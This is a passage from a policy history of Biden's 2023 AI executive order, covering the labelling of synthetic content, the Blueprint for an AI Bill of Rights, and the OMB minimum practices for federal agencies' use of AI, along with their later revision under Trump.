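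Technical knowledge mattered in deciding what to label. Forgers can evade a plan to mark all AI-generated content by using software that adds no mark. Such a plan also helps little with the telephone scams that worried Biden, because the person who answers sees no label and has no detector. Section 4.5 set a more achievable goal of letting people check that official content came from the government. The government can sign its own files regardless of what software forgers use.

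At a conference in December 2023, Prabhakar said she wanted people to be able to check that any picture or video from their government was genuine (Sternlicht 2023, *White House tech policy director says…*). She described watermarking as only "one piece of a much broader set of actions" against AI-powered scams. Her remarks show that she understood the limits of watermarking, but not that she designed section 4.5.

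The drafters were also cautious enough to ask for a study of the methods before anyone had to use them. Critics still thought the drafters relied too much on technology. Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues* argued that the order neglected public education. One of Keegan's colleagues called AI detectors "extremely unreliable". The objection about education is fair, because a label helps only people who notice it and know what it means.

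### What agencies delivered

On 29 April 2024, NIST published a draft report and took comments until 2 June, according to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. The draft drew on a public working group and replies to an earlier request for information. It was to inform the report that Commerce had to submit to OMB and the national security adviser by 26 June. It is unclear when Commerce submitted that report.

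NIST published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, in November 2024. Its summary repeats the order's list of subjects almost word for word. The staff and guest researchers it credits include Bilva Chandra, Jesse Dunietz and Elham Tabassi, the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer. They concluded that no single technique was a comprehensive solution and that most approaches might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. This was useful advice for anyone planning a labelling system, but it did not specify which one an agency should adopt.

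Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 two months later, before OMB's instructions were due. Three days after the revocation, he signed another order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, that told officials to review everything agencies had done under the first. The reviewers had little to cancel in a survey of techniques.

In December 2025, a bill in Congress took up the unfinished part of Biden's plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025) would prohibit federal officials from publishing AI-generated content without disclosing that it is AI-generated. The bill is narrower than Biden's plan, which would also have authenticated genuine material, but a law would be harder for the next president to undo than an executive order.

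### Labelling in 2026

Companies have done more than the agencies. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, six of the eight signatories that made audio or image models sat on C2PA's steering committee. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero for labelling. Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, that it put invisible watermarks in its AI images and videos and added C2PA records to the output of Canvas, its image generator.

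The July promise was only partly responsible for this labelling. Google announced SynthID in August 2023, a month later, so it must already have been developing the system. But the companies had also promised to work towards a shared technical framework, and there has been progress. In the September 2026 test, files from OpenAI and Runway carried Google's watermark as well as C2PA records.

The European Union has now imposed the labelling duty that Biden's order left out. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that binding rules would apply from 2 August 2026 to companies that make or use AI. Makers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and companies that use it to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this. There are exemptions for artistic and satirical works, according to *EU AI Content Labelling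 Rules Take Effect* (2026), and for people acting privately. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Gábor (2026) reported in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* that the rules had taken effect in Hungary and the rest of the EU. China and California also have labelling laws.

Platforms were failing to label most deepfakes when the European rules began to apply, although it is too early to judge the rules. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August, mostly by searching for subjects such as war and elections, and examined 500 of them closely. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The percentage is approximate because the sample was small and people cannot always recognise AI-generated content.

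### Who shaped the labelling policy

Experts and staff were raising the issue in spring 2023, around the time Biden first saw the fakes. If his aides' accounts are right, his alarm gave the issue political weight. Neuberger pressed companies to use watermarks, but nobody has said who proposed that agencies authenticate official content.

Reed's office and the companies wrote the July promise. It is not known who wrote section 4.5, though its separate treatment of authentication, labelling and detection suggests that they had technical help. Biden decided to include labelling in the order, and who had to do it probably depended on the limits of his legal power.

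Companies and NIST staff did most of the completed labelling work. OMB was supposed to turn the research into government-wide instructions, but Biden left office before its deadline.

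## Civil rights, workers and consumers

Another group of experts had been advising the White House since well before ChatGPT, mostly about discrimination and other harm that automated systems were already causing. OSTP announced in October 2021 that it would set out the rights people should have when companies and agencies use such systems. It published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). Biden's order adopted much of the blueprint, but mainly as instructions to federal agencies.

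### Five principles without legal force

Alondra Nelson led the work at OSTP. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped develop the Blueprint, had spent a decade studying how algorithms affect people's rights and access to services, so he was as much a technical adviser as anyone who worked on chips. The Blueprint has five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: a system should work, and someone should test it to make sure.
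- Algorithmic discrimination protections: it should not treat people worse because of their race, sex or disability, for example.
- Data privacy: it should use personal data sparingly.
- Notice and explanation: people should know that a system is in use and be able to understand what it does.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: a person should be available when the system fails.

OSTP's blog post introducing the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) gives examples such as unsafe systems for patient care and biased algorithms for hiring and credit. But the Blueprint creates no legal right that anyone can enforce, according to its disclaimer, quoted in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (Winters, 2022). An agency could therefore ignore all five principles.

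On 8 March 2023 experts on security and civil rights testified at the same Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing. RAND's Jason Matheny warned of cyberweapons, disinformation and engineered pathogens. Venkatasubramanian talked about loans, parole and algorithms that misread cancer scans. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, described a Michigan system that had wrongly flagged up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. Some victims lost wages or went bankrupt, and the state recently paid them millions of dollars.

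Civil rights advocates and security experts differed more in the harms they cited than in the remedies they proposed. Matheny wanted any regulation to take account of civil liberties, and the AI that the government buys to have privacy safeguards. Venkatasubramanian wanted testing and independent scrutiny, as many security experts did. But he and Givens were worried about ordinary software as well as the newest models. A benefits algorithm can ruin thousands of people while using a tiny fraction of the computing power that developers would later have to report to the Commerce Department.

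### What the groups asked for

On 30 June 2023 officials from the National Economic Council, OSTP and the vice president's office met union leaders. The White House (2023) reported that the unions were concerned about jobs, health, privacy and civil rights, and thought AI could improve working lives if workers helped to shape its use. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders on 12 July and rejected what she called the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public (White House, *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, 2023). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, told theGrio she was pleased that officials recognised the urgency (*VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023).

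In August, nine organisations made more specific demands in the Leadership Conference's *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*. They asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on every federal agency, contractor and recipient of federal grants, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. They wanted agencies to submit plans within 90 days, comply fully within a year and stop using any system that did not comply. OMB was already preparing guidance on agencies' use of AI, but the groups said this would not be enough by itself.

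The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Harris separately. In *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), it cited at least five Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after faulty facial recognition matches. It asked that agencies enforce existing civil rights law against discriminatory AI and that the Blueprint's protections also apply to intelligence agencies.

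The campaign grew in the autumn. More than 60 groups, including unions representing teachers, communications workers and service employees, signed a letter making much the same demands, which the Center for American Progress (2023) sent on 5 September. On 11 October, Senator Markey's office (2023) released a similar appeal from 16 Democratic members of Congress.

Axios reported in *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) that business groups opposed a binding Blueprint. In *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also complained that OSTP had not consulted enough people. The nine organisations had praised OSTP for a year of extensive consultation, including with industry.

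### What the order gave them

Sections 6, 7 and 8 of the order cover workers, civil rights and consumers. In them, the Biden administration gave agencies 21 tasks with deadlines counted from the signing. The four due within 90 days were preparatory: a meeting of civil rights offices, a health task force and two requests for advice on transport. Ten more were due at 180 days, one at 270 days and six at one year.

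The Labor Department had to publish principles for employers on job losses, pay, safety and surveillance, consulting unions as it saw fit. Other agencies then had only to consider encouraging employers to adopt them. The department also had to make clear that existing law still required employers who monitor staff with AI to pay them for all their hours.

The order told the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law and to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including bail and predictive policing. The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening, the first harm listed in the ACLU's letter. Two other departments had to address how states use algorithms to run benefit programs such as food aid, including whether people could appeal to a human.

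Much of the consumer section only encourages independent regulators to act. For example, it encourages the Federal Communications Commission to consider ways of combating AI-assisted robocalls. The section gives the health department firmer instructions, including to set up a programme for identifying clinical errors caused by AI.

None of these sections directly imposed a new duty on a private company. Legal limits explain part of this, but the president left at least one tool unused. The Center for American Progress argued in *The White House* that federal procurement law allowed him to set binding rules for contractors, who employ one in five American workers. The order only told the Labor Department to issue guidance to them on discrimination in hiring. Government lawyers had reason to be cautious, since courts had blocked Biden's use of the same law to require vaccination or testing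 and to raise contractors' minimum wage. The lack of a civil rights condition on federal grants is harder to explain, since the drafters made DNA screening a condition of research money.

### How one principle became a rule

The principle on human alternatives became a rule for agencies through OMB guidance. Section 10.1 of the order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, including minimum practices for uses that affected people's rights or safety. The order listed six practices, which it described as derived from the Blueprint and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One was to give people human consideration and a remedy when AI contributed to a decision against them.

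OMB published draft guidance on 1 November 2023, two days after the order was signed, and took comments until 5 December, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB staff must have been writing the guidance while others drafted the order. The Leadership Conference (2023) welcomed the draft and urged OMB not to weaken it.

The second step came on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed, when OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the final memorandum, M-24-10. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), turned the order's phrase about human consideration into three requirements. Agencies had to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, and how to contact the agency. Where "practicable", they also had to offer a timely human review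 to anyone who contested the result, and let people choose a human instead of the AI.

If a federal agency had run Michigan's unemployment system, M-24-10 would have required it to tell claimants that AI had marked them as fraudulent, and to offer a human review where practicable. But claimants could not have opted out, because the memorandum exempted systems used only to detect fraud from its opt-out requirement. Michigan itself would have had no obligation, since the memorandum did not cover states, even when they spent federal money.

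These were three of 15 minimum practices. Nine applied to any AI that affected rights or safety, including an impact assessment, realistic testing and a review by someone who had not helped to build the system. The other six applied only to AI that affected rights. Agencies had to check, for example, whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, and stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

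The rules covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a significant decision or action. OMB listed 28 kinds of use that it presumed to qualify, such as screening job applicants, diagnosing patients and controlling dams. Even a simple system with few parameters could qualify, whereas the compute reports depended on a model's size.

### Who had to obey, and who was exempt

OMB's memo M-24-10 bound nearly every federal agency, including the independent regulators that Biden's order could only encourage. OMB could bind those regulators because it also acted under the AI in Government Act of 2020, which defines "agency" more broadly. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI. That deadline fell thirteen months after Biden signed the order, close to the one year that the civil rights groups had asked for. But agencies' compliance plans were not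 due until September 2024, nearly eleven months after the signing instead of the three the groups had wanted.

An agency could ask OMB for up to one more year to comply. Its chief AI officer, a post that the order required, could also waive a practice that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB and normally publish a summary. But the same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency, a duty that is hard to combine with deciding when to waive safeguards. Members of the public could not enforce the memorandum, because it gave them no new rights.

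OMB's rules covered federal law enforcement but not local police. OMB presumed that facial recognition, crime forecasting, vehicle tracking and risk assessments of immigrants affected rights, so agencies had to test such systems for bias. But investigators did not have to consult a suspect or offer an opt-out, and they could delay telling someone that AI had led to action against them.

Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. The memorandum also excluded AI in national security systems, which the order left to the later national security memorandum. The civil rights groups therefore got much of what they wanted on federal policing but very little on intelligence. Venkatasubramanian told Boak and O'Brien on the day of the signing that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the borders, had been one of the government's hardest problems.

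### The replacement of 2025

Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel M-24-10, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Three days later, he signed another order directing OMB to revise the memo. OMB issued a replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). Biden's minimum practices had therefore been mandatory for about four months, and the deadline for any agency with a full year's extension had not yet arrived.

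The new memorandum replaces the separate categories for rights and safety with a single one, "high-impact" AI. This category still includes effects on access to government services and on health and safety, according to the legal analysis *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies still need a chief AI officer and risk management for high-impact uses, as AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises. But the tone is different. When the White House (2025) released the policy, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

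The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in 2026 that the replacement had similar elements to Biden's guidance but was more flexible and left more to each agency. The headline of continuity is therefore slightly overstated, because a safeguard that agencies can adjust may protect people in one department and not in another.

Congress probably helped the rules survive. The 2020 law required OMB to issue policy on federal use of AI and to identify ways of reducing discriminatory effects. Trump could change that policy, but he needed a new law to drop it entirely, whereas he could end the compute reports without one.

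### One team or rival camps?

Some evidence suggests that the order was a bargain in which the White House gave each camp its own sections. Boak and O'Brien reported significant pressure from Democratic allies, including labour and civil rights groups. Different people led the domestic and security parts, and the drafters left bias out of the tests that AI developers had to report.

When Buchanan said at CSIS that "the same people" wrote the administration's AI policy, he was responding to a complaint about the contrast between the 2024 national security memorandum and two earlier documents, the order and the Blueprint, not about rival camps within the order. He described the order as a narrower and more concrete version of the Blueprint's vision, and thought any apparent tension came from a disagreement about whether safety slows technology down. He believed safety speeds technology up,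 as safety standards had done for railways.

He cannot have been literally right about the authors. Venkatasubramanian had left OSTP before drafting of the order began. By September 2023 Nelson, one of the Blueprint's leading authors, was advising the Leadership Conference's new technology centre, according to The Conversation's *Biden's executive order puts civil rights in the middle*. The Leadership Conference was then lobbying the White House over the order.

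Buchanan has a better case on consistency. M-24-10 dealt with safety and rights together, and nine of its practices applied to both. The two agendas rarely conflicted, because the safety agenda mainly placed duties on developers of huge models and the rights agenda mainly placed them on agencies. They did conflict over how security agencies should use AI themselves, and the drafters put off that decision. The order was probably a coalition's document, which one team under Reed could write without often having to choose between the partners.

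### What each group of experts obtained

| | Security experts | Civil rights experts |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Section 4, in eight parts | Sections 6 to 9 and part of section 10 |
| Strongest duty | Developers and cluster owners report to Commerce | Agencies follow minimum practices or stop using the AI |
| When it began | 90 days after the signing | 13 months after the signing |
| Position in late 2026 | Compute reports gone, DNA screening stricter | Minimum practices replaced by more flexible rules |

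The security experts got faster results, and only they obtained a direct duty on AI companies. The civil rights experts had more sections of the order, but many of the tasks were to study, advise or encourage. Their main success, the minimum practices for agencies' AI systems, carried the tougher sanction. An agency had to stop using a system that failed them unless it had a waiver or an extension, whereas Commerce could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The president has far more power over his own departments than over private firms, which probably explains this difference better than either group's skill at lobbying.

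### Who was behind the protections

Researchers and civil rights groups raised the issue years before the order, and in 2020 Congress asked for action on discrimination in federal AI. The minimum practices have the clearest origin of any measure in the order, because the order names the Blueprint and NIST's framework as their sources. Technical staff at OSTP and NIST had therefore proposed most of the content of these practices before political leaders took it up.

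Kelly is the most likely lead author of the domestic sections. OMB wrote M-24-10 in coordination with OSTP, but which staff members drafted it is unknown. The advocates' letters may have helped get the Blueprint named in the order, but OMB had planned its guidance before the advocates wrote.

Biden decided to make parts of the Blueprint binding on agencies, but not on contractors, grant recipients or intelligence work. Young approved the detailed rules, and Trump's OMB later loosened them. Agencies were responsible for applying the rules, along with their chief AI officers, who also decided on most of the waivers.
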